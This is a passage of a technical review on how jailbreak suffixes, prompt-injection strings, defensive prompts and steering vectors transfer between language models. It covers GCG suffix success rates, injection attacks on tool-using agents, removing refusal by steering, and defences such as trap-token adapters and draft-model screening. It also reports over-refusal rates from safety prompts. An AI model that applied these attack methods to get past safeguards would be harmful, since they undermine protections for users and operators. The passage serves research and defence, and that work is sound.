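For example, suppose activations had only two numbers and r were (1, 0). If adding a suffix changed a request's activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the refusal connectivity would be 5, the suffix push would be 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift would be 5 − 1 = 4.

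They then fitted a logistic regression that uses these three quantities and their pairwise products to predict the odds that a suffix jailbreaks a request. The regression also gave each request and each suffix its own adjustment, because some requests are easy to jailbreak with almost any suffix and some suffixes work on almost every request. The coefficients in the table are for a one-standard-deviation increase in each quantity, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

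| | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variance explained by the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen | −1.29* | 3.05* | 0.29* | 0.688 |
| Within Vicuna | −4.85* | 3.45* | −0.78* | 0.495 |
| Within Llama 2 | −1.38* | 3.61* | −0.28* | 0.592 |
| Within Llama 3.2 | −0.18 | 1.06* | 0.53* | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.2 to Qwen | −1.26* | 1.34* | 0.53* | 0.354 |
| Qwen to Llama 3.2 | −1.64 | −0.99 | 1.59 | 0.040 |

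Within a single model, suffix push has the largest coefficient, except in Vicuna, where refusal connectivity has a larger one. Qwen's coefficient of 3.05 means one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 (e^3.05) when the other quantities are at their averages. A suffix with a 5% chance of working would then have a 53% chance. In Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by only 2.9, which would raise a 5% chance to 13%.

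The role of the orthogonal shift is less clear. In a regression on its own, it is associated with more success in all four models, with a coefficient of 2.54 in Llama 2. Once the regression includes the other quantities, Llama 2's coefficient falls to −0.28 and Vicuna's also becomes negative. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably also move the activation in other directions, so the shift's coefficient on its own includes some of the push's effect.

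Ball and colleagues found that suffixes tuned for one request had only a weak tendency to work better on requests with a similar meaning. Similarity of meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variance, and almost none in Vicuna. The coefficients were statistically significant in every model, but with 990,000 observations even a trivial effect will be significant.

The importance of suffix push is perhaps not very surprising, since a suffix that stops a model from refusing ought to move its activations away from refusal. The regression therefore describes how suffixes work at least as much as it predicts which ones will work. The regression is also of limited use for screening suffixes before trying them on a target model, because measuring the push requires running the suffix through that model, and a tester who can do that could read its full reply instead.

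Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models with 9,900 observations in each direction. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the three quantities explained 35% of the variance, and the coefficients had the same signs as those within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, they explained 4%, and none of the coefficients was significant. Adding the adjustments for individual requests and suffixes raised this to 98%, but so few suffixes worked in this direction that those adjustments could account for nearly every success. Ball and colleagues also attribute the weak fit to the low number of successes. The result therefore doesn't show that a different mechanism governs transfer to Llama 3.2. The two models have 1 and 3 billion parameters, so neither regression is evidence about transfer to a much larger model.

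Armstrong and colleagues successfully translated refusal directions between models, but this does not imply that suffixes should transfer as well. A translated direction acts directly on the target model's refusal mechanism, whereas a suffix affects it only through the model's processing of very odd text, so attacks on inputs and attacks on activations can behave quite differently.

### Tests on larger and newer models

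The best recent evidence on frontier models concerns prompt injection, a related attack on agents (models that act through tools such as email). An attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, and hopes the agent carries it out. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to tune meaningless text on both sides of such an instruction. They tuned the text on Qwen3-4B, then tried it unchanged on seven other models. They measured success by the agent's actions, such as whether it had sent the requested email, so they didn't need a judge to interpret replies.

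The transfer test covered 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It included only text that had worked at least once on the source, so there was always something to carry over. The table gives success rates in percent for text tuned on one combination and on many.

| Target model | Tuned on one combination | Tuned on many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
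| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the attack still worked fairly often on a model with almost 60 times as many parameters as the source, so the failure between two sizes of Llama 2 evidently does not generalize to all model families. However, the tuned text contributed less than these rates suggest, because the rates in the table do not subtract how often the instruction succeeded without it. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four simulated workplaces, about 20% in another, and almost never in the remaining two.

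Transfer to other developers' models almost completely failed, but near-zero transfer from a small model doesn't rule out a serious weakness. Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly, using another language model to rewrite the injected text repeatedly after seeing how GPT-5 responded. This method requires no access to the target's parameters. About 4.7% of these attacks succeeded, and for 30% of the 80 combinations at least one of four separate attempts succeeded. The gap between these results and the transfer results is not purely a loss in transfer, because the attack method changed as well as the model used for tuning. Outsiders can't measure that loss exactly, because a native baseline would require running GCG on GPT-5 itself.

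All four commercial targets date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable models. Success rates for commercial models go out of date quickly anyway, because developers can change the model or add filters without announcing it. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a different suffix attack in *TrapSuffix*. Suffixes from Vicuna-13B worked on GPT-3.5 for 2% of requests, far below the 2023 rates, even though Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations should favour transfer. Suffixes from Llama-3-8B worked for 14% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 20% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack, judge and model versions all differ from those of 2023, so we can't tell from these figures how much GPT-3.5 itself has changed.

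### A small change to the model can break transfer

Du and colleagues designed a defence, TrapSuffix, that exploits the fragility of suffixes. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, taking up about 16 megabytes. The training steers the search for suffixes towards certain rare "trap" tokens, so that the search either stalls or produces a suffix containing these tokens, which the defender can recognise.

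Suffixes tuned on the original versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B worked well on those models but had a success rate of zero on their adapted copies. An adapted copy has the same size and design as its original and shares nearly all its parameters. The two would probably be very similar by Angell and colleagues' measure, so this result may be an exception to their finding that highly similar models always showed substantial transfer.

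Du and colleagues trained the copies specifically to resist suffixes, so their results don't show that light fine-tuning in general blocks them. Suffixes transfer at high rates between Mistral and Starling models and their relatives, which suggests that ordinary further training often leaves them working.

The paper's account of the opposite direction is less convincing. It reports that suffixes tuned on the adapted copies sometimes work on the original models but always fail on the copies, and it describes transfer as near zero in both directions. However, it doesn't count an attack as successful if the suffix contains a trap token. With one attack method, 91 attempts got harmful answers from the adapted models, but the reported success rate is zero because all 91 suffixes were traceable. Tracing an attacker is useful, but the model has still given a harmful answer. The counting rule probably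 has little effect on the result for suffixes tuned on the original models, since those suffixes showed no traceable pattern.

This defence would make an original model a poor stand-in for its protected copy. Suffixes that a red team collected on the public version would fail on the protected version, even if a fresh search on the protected version could succeed. Du and colleagues ran fresh searches, including some by an attacker who knew all the trap tokens and avoided them. None of these succeeded on Qwen-2.5-7B, even with 4,000 search steps. This is much better evidence for the defence than the failure of old suffixes, though the searches used only GCG.

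### Small models as an early warning

Transfer can also help a defender when it runs from large models to small ones. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) use a very small model to screen prompts before they reach a large model. The small model writes 20 draft replies to each prompt, and a safety classifier, LlamaGuard 2, checks every draft. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the drafts (at least four), the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model, and the user never sees the drafts.

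To test this, Cai and colleagues used GCG and two other attack methods to generate 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. They then collected over 4 million replies from six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Individual jailbreak prompts often failed to get a harmful reply from a small model, but harmless prompts almost never got one. The screen relies on this difference alone, so it can catch a jailbreak that transfers in only some of the 20 drafts.

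Cai and colleagues argue that even one harmful draft in 20 is a warning sign, but the rule in their main tests requires at least four. If each draft independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 20 would be 88%, and the chance of at least four would be 13%. At 30% per draft, the chance of at least four rises to 89%. The screen therefore depends on fairly reliable transfer, unless the defender lowers the threshold and accepts more false alarms.

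The best version used OPT-125M, which has about 1/560 as many parameters as the 70B Llama. It reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with LlamaGuard 2 applied to the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for GCG attacks but only 7.7% for AutoDAN attacks. The average reduction was 17.4% compared with LlamaGuard 2 applied to the large model's finished reply, but the standard deviation across settings was 44.7%, so the screen must have missed more attacks than LlamaGuard 2 in some settings.

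The screen's main advantage is speed. It rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's reply and then checking it took over 334 seconds in the slowest case. All of these methods handled 98–99% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 88% for a simpler filter that blocks improbable text.

These results are weaker evidence that suffixes transfer than they first appear. OPT-125M was not trained to refuse requests, so it might give a harmful reply to a harmful request with or without a suffix. Cai and colleagues compare jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, but isolating the suffix's effect would require comparing the same harmful requests with and without it. The screen may work mainly because a model that cannot refuse makes a request's harmful content explicit enough for a classifier to recognise. That would help defenders, because the screen could then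 catch suffixes that do not transfer at all.

It could also mean more false alarms than the 98% figure suggests. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. If a parent asked which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a model that never learned to refuse might write a harmful draft, and the screen would then block a reasonable question.

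## Carrying over optimized prompts

An automated search can also look for text that improves a model's behaviour, and this text can be copied to another model as easily as an adversarial suffix. Prompts tuned on small models often help larger ones with ordinary tasks, sometimes about as much as prompts tuned on the larger model itself, but they can also make the larger model perform worse. There is much less evidence about safety prompts, and much of it covers only how many attacks are blocked, not how many harmless requests the model starts to refuse.

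### How a search produces a prompt

Automatic prompt optimization needs a starting prompt, some example inputs and a way to score outputs. The search generates new wordings, runs the model with them on the examples, then keeps and revises the wordings that score best. The model's parameters stay fixed.

Several of the experiments below use GEPA, a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

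1. Pick a prompt from the pool, favouring those with the best score on many individual examples.
2. Run the model with this prompt on a few examples, and record its reasoning, its outputs and written feedback on what went wrong.
3. Give the record to a language model, the reviser, which rewrites the prompt to fix the errors.
4. If the new prompt scores higher on the same few examples, score it on a larger validation set and add it to the pool.

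GEPA then returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. During the search, it picks prompts to revise from all those that score highest on at least one example, which keeps it from getting stuck on one approach. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 when the search always revised the current best prompt. The optimized prompts are readable. In one, a one-line instruction to write a search query grew into a page of advice, including a warning against just paraphrasing the user's question.

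Other methods swap individual tokens, as GCG does for adversarial suffixes, and usually produce strings that people can't read. These sometimes transfer too, but very unevenly, even within a model family. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that a harmless string tuned on Qwen3-1.7B to make the model answer in German worked on 95% of prompts on that model and 60% on Qwen3-4B. A similar string tuned on Gemma-2-2B worked on 90% of prompts there but only 5% on Gemma-2-9B, though there is no result for a string tuned on Gemma-2-9B itself to compare this with. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that unreadable equivalents of ordinary prompts, tuned on Vicuna, got the top rating for faithfulness more than half the time on every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku.

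### How much of the gain carries over

Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini. Their six tasks included answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench), finding evidence for claims (HoVer) and delegating work without leaking private information (PUPA). The other two were sets of maths problems. The average scores were:

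- Qwen3-8B scored 45.23 with untuned prompts and 54.85 with its own tuned prompts, a gain of 9.62 points.
- GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.03 with untuned prompts and 62.03 with Qwen's tuned prompts, a gain of 9.00 points.
- GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.22 with prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself, a gain of 12.19 points.

The transferred prompts therefore kept 74% of the native gain (9.00 ÷ 12.19). Dividing by the gain on the source would give 94%, but that figure doesn't reflect how much the target could have gained.

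Half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, and without it the share of the native prompts' gain that carried over falls to 62%. That share ranged from 19% on one set of maths problems to 156% on HoVer, where the transferred prompts beat the native ones. It was 72% on PUPA, the closest of the six tasks to a safety test, although PUPA doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists attacks.

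Tests on more pairs of models show less consistent transfer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested GEPA prompts between 11 models on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt optimized on another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% relative to the untuned prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 transfers between models on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and did not change in two. The prompt with the largest gain on the model it was optimized on, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. A prompt from Jev 1.13, a weak model that can only choose from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven other models.

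Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*. They tuned prompts on cheap models, then tested them on more expensive models against native prompts, which were tuned on those models directly. The transferred prompt matched or beat the native one in 36 of 48 tests, and its worst shortfall was 6.12% of the native score. That shortfall is larger as a share of the gain from tuning. The untuned prompt scored 48.0 in that test, the transferred one 58.3 and the native one 62.1, so the transferred prompt kept 73% of the native prompt's gain.

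The table shows that results vary widely. Scores are percentages except in the last row, which uses F0.5, a measure of grammar-correction accuracy that penalises wrong corrections more than missed ones. That row comes from *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), and its starting prompt was already detailed.

| Task and source | Tuned on → used on | Starting prompt | Transferred | Native |
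|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B → GPT-4.1 mini | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 |
| IFBench, Oved and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.1 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Chess, Lesort and colleagues | Jev 1.13 → DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 17.59 | 16.28 |
| Grammar, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* | Gemini → Qwen3-8B | 50.74 | 23.64 | 52.28 |

On Gemini 3.5 Flash, even the native prompt did worse than the untuned one, so there was no gain to carry over. Part of the collapse in the grammar test may come from batch size, because the Gemini prompt was meant for batches of 15 sentences and Qwen3-8B works best with five.

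The target model's size has no consistent effect. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), prompts tuned on Qwen3-1.7B to make creative writing more varied helped a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more than they helped the source model, but helped a 32-billion-parameter one less. The two larger models also differ in design. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts written by GPT-4o improved Llama 3.1 by 7.88% at 8 billion parameters, 5.33% at 70 billion and 3.95% at 405 billion.

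A team might use the small model only to choose among existing wordings. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes tend to perform best with the same prompts when answering questions, and used small models to pick prompts for larger ones. But *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which prompt rankings for different models agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.238 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

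*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the drop in performance from reusing a prompt on another model "model drifting" and describes it as common and severe. Its method tunes prompts for both models on a few tasks, learns from these pairs how to rewrite one model's prompts for the other, and then applies the rewriting to new tasks. Readable prompts are therefore a partial exception to the rule that text has to be carried over unchanged, although learning the rewriting still takes some tuning on the target model.

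### The model that writes the revisions

Oved and colleagues' main comparison changes both the model used for the search and the reviser of the prompts. The transferred prompts came from a search on a cheap model with a strong reviser, whereas in the native searches the target model revised its own prompts. A transferred prompt could therefore perform better because it had a better reviser.

They separated the two effects on IFBench with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. Each search scored prompts on either GPT-4.1 nano or Haiku, and used either Haiku or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 to write the revisions. The table gives each resulting prompt's score on Haiku, where the untuned prompt scored 21.3%.

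| | Haiku revises | Sonnet 5 revises |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on GPT-4.1 nano | 39.5 | 54.6 |
| Tuned on Haiku | 47.1 | 56.0 |

The transferred prompt kept 71% of the native gain when Haiku was the reviser in both searches, and 96% when Sonnet 5 was. A team that can afford a strong model for only a few calls should probably use it to write the revisions, since they take under 5% of the calls in a search.

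The two transferred prompts scored almost the same on nano, 41.2% with Haiku's revisions and 40.2% with Sonnet 5's. Testing only on nano would have given a team no reason to choose the prompt that was 15 points better on the target. This experiment covers only one task, with three runs per cell. A strong reviser is evidently not enough to make prompts transfer well. In the chess tests, every method that used a reviser used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves far more puzzles than any of the target models, yet a third of the transfers lowered accuracy.

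### Why a prompt might suit only one model

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between model families, while rules for output structure and provider-specific formatting need adapting. But formatting advice can help every model when the task demands a certain format. On HotpotQA, which gives credit only for an exact match, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.4% with the untuned prompt, less than the much cheaper Flash-Lite. Oved and colleagues attribute this to Pro's tendency to write more than a bare short answer. A prompt tuned on Flash-Lite raised Pro's score to 58.0%. Some of the strong transfer on HotpotQA may therefore come from better formatting of answers the models could already produce.

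A prompt may also correct a weakness that the larger model lacks. If a small model often fails to check dates, the search will add reminders to check them, which a better model doesn't need and might follow too strictly. *Surrogate Fidelity* explains its negative results this way, and the smaller gains for larger Llama models are consistent with this explanation, but neither result isolates the cause.

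Oved and colleagues suggest that a weak source model can be an advantage, because prompts optimized on it have to state explicitly what a stronger model would have inferred. Their transferred prompts were typically 29% longer than the native ones and used words such as "must" and "never" at a higher rate. They did not test this explanation by varying only how explicit a prompt was, and the strong reviser may have caused the difference.

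Models also differ in their instruction hierarchy, meaning how much priority they give to the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) over the user's messages. This could matter most for safety prompts, which often have to override what the user asks for. This difference is a plausible explanation, but these experiments don't separate it from all the other differences between models.

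### Defensive strings

The ideal experiment on safety prompts would tune one prompt on a small model and another on the large one, then test both on the large model and compare how many attacks are blocked and how many harmless requests are refused. The closest published tests each omit part of this. High transfer on HotpotQA or chess can't replace the missing evidence, because those tasks have no attacker and no penalty for excessive caution.

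In an early test, *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) tuned a 20-token defensive string on Llama-2-7B, using 25 harmful requests. Every 50 steps, the search picked the jailbreak that worked best against the current string. Between those steps, it swapped tokens in the string to make a safe reply more likely despite that jailbreak. The deployer adds the finished string after the user's text.

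The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and with the string. PAIR is an attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request until it succeeds. The next column averages six attacks, including PAIR, on a different, broader set of requests called HarmBench. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversations out of 10.

| Model | PAIR | Six attacks on HarmBench | MT-Bench |
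|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 4 → 0 | 9.7 → 3.2 | 6.18 → 6.05 |
| Vicuna-13B | 82 → 16 | 48.0 → 29.6 | 6.57 → 5.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 6 | 27.2 → 18.5 | 8.32 → 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 50 → 6 | 19.2 → 15.7 | 9.32 → 9.20 |

Against PAIR, the string improved GPT-4 by 44 points, while the source could improve by only 4. This is less remarkable than it looks, because adding a few examples to the prompt, without any tuned string, also reduced GPT-4's attack success rate to 10%. On HarmBench, the string stopped 67% of the successful attacks on the source but only 18% of those on GPT-4. Even though the string was tuned on PAIR attacks, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, so HarmBench's broader range of requests may explain much of this difference.

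We can't compute what share of the native effect the string kept, because Zhou and colleagues did not tune strings on the other models. They suggest that the string strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. This would explain why it did little against handwritten jailbreaks for Vicuna (79% to 70%), which had little safety training, but they did not test this directly.

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied how defences transfer on a much larger scale, with 82 models from 24 providers. They optimized prompt-based defences on some of the models and used them on the rest. To match each remaining model with a source, they sent the same queries to all the models, converted the responses into vectors and picked the source whose responses were closest on average. This worked 4.1% better than choosing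 a source from the same provider, and three well-chosen sources gave most of the benefit of tuning a defence for every model. The method needs only the models' responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models, unlike similarity measures based on activations.

Their rule for choosing the best defence uses only the attack success rate, so a prompt that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score.

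### Harmless requests and the refusal threshold

Zhou and colleagues say their string did not cause unnecessary refusals, but for ordinary use they report only MT-Bench and a general-knowledge test. Neither focuses on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports results on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs such requests with harmful ones. With the original safety instruction, only 1.11% of attacks succeeded, but the model refused 44.09% of the harmless requests.

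Further tuning often made this worse. Soft prompts, which are tuned vectors rather than words, brought the attack success rate close to zero but raised over-refusal by roughly 6 to 15 points. Of 11 prompts made of ordinary tokens, three reduced both rates, though none of the reductions in attack success was statistically significant. The experiment tested transfer to a new benchmark, so it does not show how the prompts would perform on another model.

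*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) helps explain why blocking more attacks tends to come with refusing more harmless requests. It distinguishes between a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones and its threshold for refusing, and reports that system prompts had larger and more consistent effects on the threshold. A prompt that only lowers the threshold makes the model refuse more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones.

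The same change in threshold can have very different effects on two models. Suppose each request gets a suspicion score, and the model refuses if the score is above its threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful requests follow the same curve with mean 2. If a safety prompt lowers the threshold by 0.5, the refusal rates might change as follows:

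| | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive model | 1.5 → 1.0 | 69% → 84% | 7% → 16% |
| Cautious model | 0.5 → 0.0 | 93% → 98% | 31% → 50% |

The prompt looks worthwhile on the permissive model, where it stops 15 more harmful requests in every hundred and blocks 9 more harmless ones. On the cautious model, it stops only 4 or 5 more harmful requests and blocks 19 more harmless ones. The prompt has exactly the same effect on both models' thresholds, but a team that tuned it on the permissive model could badly underestimate how many harmless requests it would block on the cautious one.

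Real models can differ by even more. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the same safety system prompt to two models that take both images and text raised refusals of harmless requests from 15.3% to 40.3% on Qwen3-VL, but only from 2.3% to 5.7% on VisionReasoner. The different starting points probably explain part of this gap. Under the bell-curve assumption, the threshold change that took Qwen3-VL to 40.3% would have taken VisionReasoner to about 11%. VisionReasoner reached only 5.7%, so the prompt probably also moved Qwen3-VL's threshold further than VisionReasoner's.

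## Translating a steering vector into a larger model

The usual way to translate a steering vector is to multiply it by a matrix that predicts the larger model's activations from the small model's. Researchers can find this matrix without labelled examples of the behaviour they want to change.

### The procedure

1. Build the vector on the source model, as a difference of average activations at one layer.
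2. Run the source and target models on the same ordinary text, such as web pages, and record the activations of both at the chosen layers.
3. Fit an affine map to these pairs. This means finding a matrix M and an offset b such that, when h is the source's activation, Mh + b is as close as possible to the target's.
4. Multiply the steering vector by M and rescale the result to length 1.
5. Multiply the result by some strength and add it to the target's activations at the layer from step 2.

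Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, M has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, so there are about 8.3 million numbers to fit. A map with this many numbers can easily fit noise, so most researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, choose M and b to minimise

Σ ‖h_T(x) − M h_S(x) − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

where h_S(x) and h_T(x) are the source's and target's activations for a text x, and the sum runs over all the texts. They choose λ, the size of the penalty, by testing several values on text left out of the fitting. Bonás and colleagues do the same after reducing each model's activations to the directions in which they vary most.

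The rescaling in step 4 matters because activation lengths differ greatly between models. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They and Vitenko therefore set the steering strength as a fraction of the length of the target model's activation.

Suppose the source's activations have two numbers, the target's have three, and the fitted matrix has rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Each row produces one number of the translated vector, so the source direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes:

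- 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6
- 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4

The vector (0.6, 1.6, 1.4) has length √(0.36 + 2.56 + 1.96) ≈ 2.21. Dividing by this length gives about (0.27, 0.72, 0.63), so at a strength of 10 the researcher would add about (2.7, 7.2, 6.3) to the target's activations.

### Why the offset cancels

Step 4 uses the matrix but not the offset, because a steering vector is a difference between two activations. If adding v changes the source's activation from h to h + v, the map's prediction for the target changes by

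(M(h + v) + b) − (Mh + b) = Mv.

The same is true of averages. If a researcher translates every source activation and then subtracts the averages, the result is again M times the source's vector.

Bello and colleagues instead write the translated vector as Av + p, where A is their matrix and p is the offset. If the offset in the example were (1, 0, −1), keeping it would give (1.6, 1.6, 0.4), about 37 degrees from the correct direction. Vectors v and −v would also no longer translate to opposite vectors, and a source vector of zero would become p. How much this matters depends on how long p is compared with Av. If their experiments followed the formula, their results may understate how well translation can work.

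The offset is still needed when fitting the map. Suppose each activation is a single number, and the source model's values are 1, 2 and 3 while the target model's are 11, 12 and 13. With an offset of 10, the best multiplier is 1. Without an offset, it is about 5.3, because the multiplier also has to make up for the gap between the two averages. In a model with thousands of dimensions, this error can change a vector's direction as well as its length.

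### Why an affine map might exist

Bello and colleagues propose the linear representation transferability hypothesis for models with the same tokenizer and training data. They hypothesize that some affine map from a layer in one model to a layer in the other approximately turns the source's activation into the target's for any text resembling the training data. They deliberately leave "approximately" undefined and note that more than one map may work.

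The derivation starts from a universal list of features, such as "this text is in French", each with its own vector in a large shared space. A text activates a few of these features to various degrees. Let u be the sum of the active features' vectors, weighted by how active each one is. In a slightly simplified notation, each model's activation is a compressed copy of u plus a constant:

h_S = P_S u + b_S and h_T = P_T u + b_T

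Solving the first equation for u with a pseudo-inverse P_S⁺ (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square) and substituting into the second gives

h_T = A h_S + p, where A = P_T P_S⁺ and p = b_T − A b_S.

This assumes that the same features are active to the same degree in both models. It also assumes that u can be recovered from the small model's activation, which is doubtful because the shared space has more dimensions than that activation. For example, if u has three numbers, and the small model keeps the first two while the large one keeps all three, the formula translates (u₁, u₂) into (u₁, u₂, 0). If the third number is correlated with the other two, a fitted map could do somewhat better by predicting it from them. But if the small model doesn't represent a concept at all, it has no steering vector for that concept to translate.

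Bello and colleagues' evidence for the shared features comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that express each activation as a weighted sum of a few feature vectors from a long list. They used least squares to predict the 2B Gemma's list for layer 20 from the 9B Gemma's list for the same layer, each containing 16,384 feature vectors. The total error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) was about 114, much lower than for random matrices of the same shape.

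This is probably not evidence of anything. If each feature vector has length 1, as is common in these autoencoders, the 2B model's whole list has a total length of √16,384 = 128, so an error of 114 means the prediction misses most of it. Using 3,584 columns to predict an unrelated list of that length would leave an error of about 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113. The random matrices may have had larger errors only because their entries were larger. The comparison also matches features by their position in the lists, and there is no reason to expect separately trained autoencoders to put features in the same order.

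### From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B

The steering experiments are better evidence. Bello and colleagues fitted maps on 10 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. For the instruction-tuned models, they used a mixture that was one-third chat data. Each map took about 200 minutes to fit on a single chip. In one demonstration, a translated vector meant to make the model mention dogs led the 9B model to continue an unrelated sentence with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!"

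For capital letters, dogs and French, translating directly from the autoencoder's features steered the 9B model more effectively than translating the small model's activations did. This fits the derivation, because starting from the features avoids having to recover them from a compressed copy.

The refusal test used the reverse of the refusal direction, built from 128 harmless instructions and 128 harmful requests, so adding it should make the model refuse less. It was added at a range of strengths while the 9B model answered harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as harmless or harmful. The translated vector had about the same effect as the 9B model's own vector.

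However, each point on their curves is an average of only 15 replies. When half of the replies are harmful, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 15), or about 13 percentage points, so two vectors would have to differ by about 36 points at a given strength before we could distinguish the difference from noise. The translated vector clearly works, but it could be noticeably weaker than the native one without the difference being detectable in this test.

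They also compared the two vectors on 13 sets of questions with two possible answers. One question asks whether the model would agree that it could pursue its goals better by being secretive. The score is the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the answer that shows the behaviour, minus its logit for the other answer. At each steering strength, they calculated the correlation across questions between scores with native steering and scores with translated steering. The average correlation ranged from 0.73, for preferring immediate rewards, to 0.98, for believing that humans are not watching.

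These correlations are weaker evidence that the translated vector works like the native one than they look. Both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would be perfectly correlated even without any steering. Correlation is also unaffected by uniform shifts. If the native vector raised every score by 2 and the translated one did nothing, the correlation would still be 1.

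The squared differences between the scores would reveal such a shift. They averaged only 0.005 to 0.096, which corresponds to typical score differences of roughly 0.07 to 0.31. Differences this size would mean excellent transfer if the native vector moved the scores by 3, but very little if it moved them by 0.3. The ratio of the translated vector's effect to the native vector's effect would have been much more informative.

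Bello and colleagues left open whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer a 70-billion-parameter one, a size ratio of 700. Armstrong and colleagues and Vitenko have since tested ratios of about 70 and 138, but their source models had at least a billion parameters, so the question is still open for smaller sources. A 100-million-parameter model may not represent many of the concepts that safety researchers care about, in which case the size ratio would not be the main obstacle.

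### Choosing the text

A good map has to be fitted on text in which the relevant activations vary. Armstrong and colleagues got about half of the native effect on refusal when they fitted maps on ordinary questions alone, and 2% when they used only grade-school maths problems. Adding harmful and harmless prompts to the ordinary questions gave the full effect, or 88% of it when the added prompts came from other datasets.

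They attribute this to the penalty in ridge regression. If the source's activations hardly vary along some direction in the fitting text, the data contain little information about the matching direction in the target, and the penalty shrinks that part of the map towards zero. Suppose the squared variation along one of the main axes of the source's activations sums to s. If the two models correspond linearly, the map keeps a share s ÷ (s + λ) of any vector along that axis.

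For example, suppose λ is 10 and s is 90 along one axis and 1 along another. The map keeps 90% of a vector's component along the first axis and about 9% along the second. The steering vector (0.6, 0.8) therefore shrinks to about (0.54, 0.07) before the map converts it to the target's coordinates. Rescaling it to its original length gives (0.99, 0.13), which is still missing most of the second component. If that component makes the model refuse, the translated vector will have very little effect on refusal.

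Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score is the share of the vector's length that remains, about 0.54 here. In more than 16,000 runs, the score tracked how well translated tools worked. A team can calculate it from the steering vector, the source's activations and λ before trying the vector on the target.

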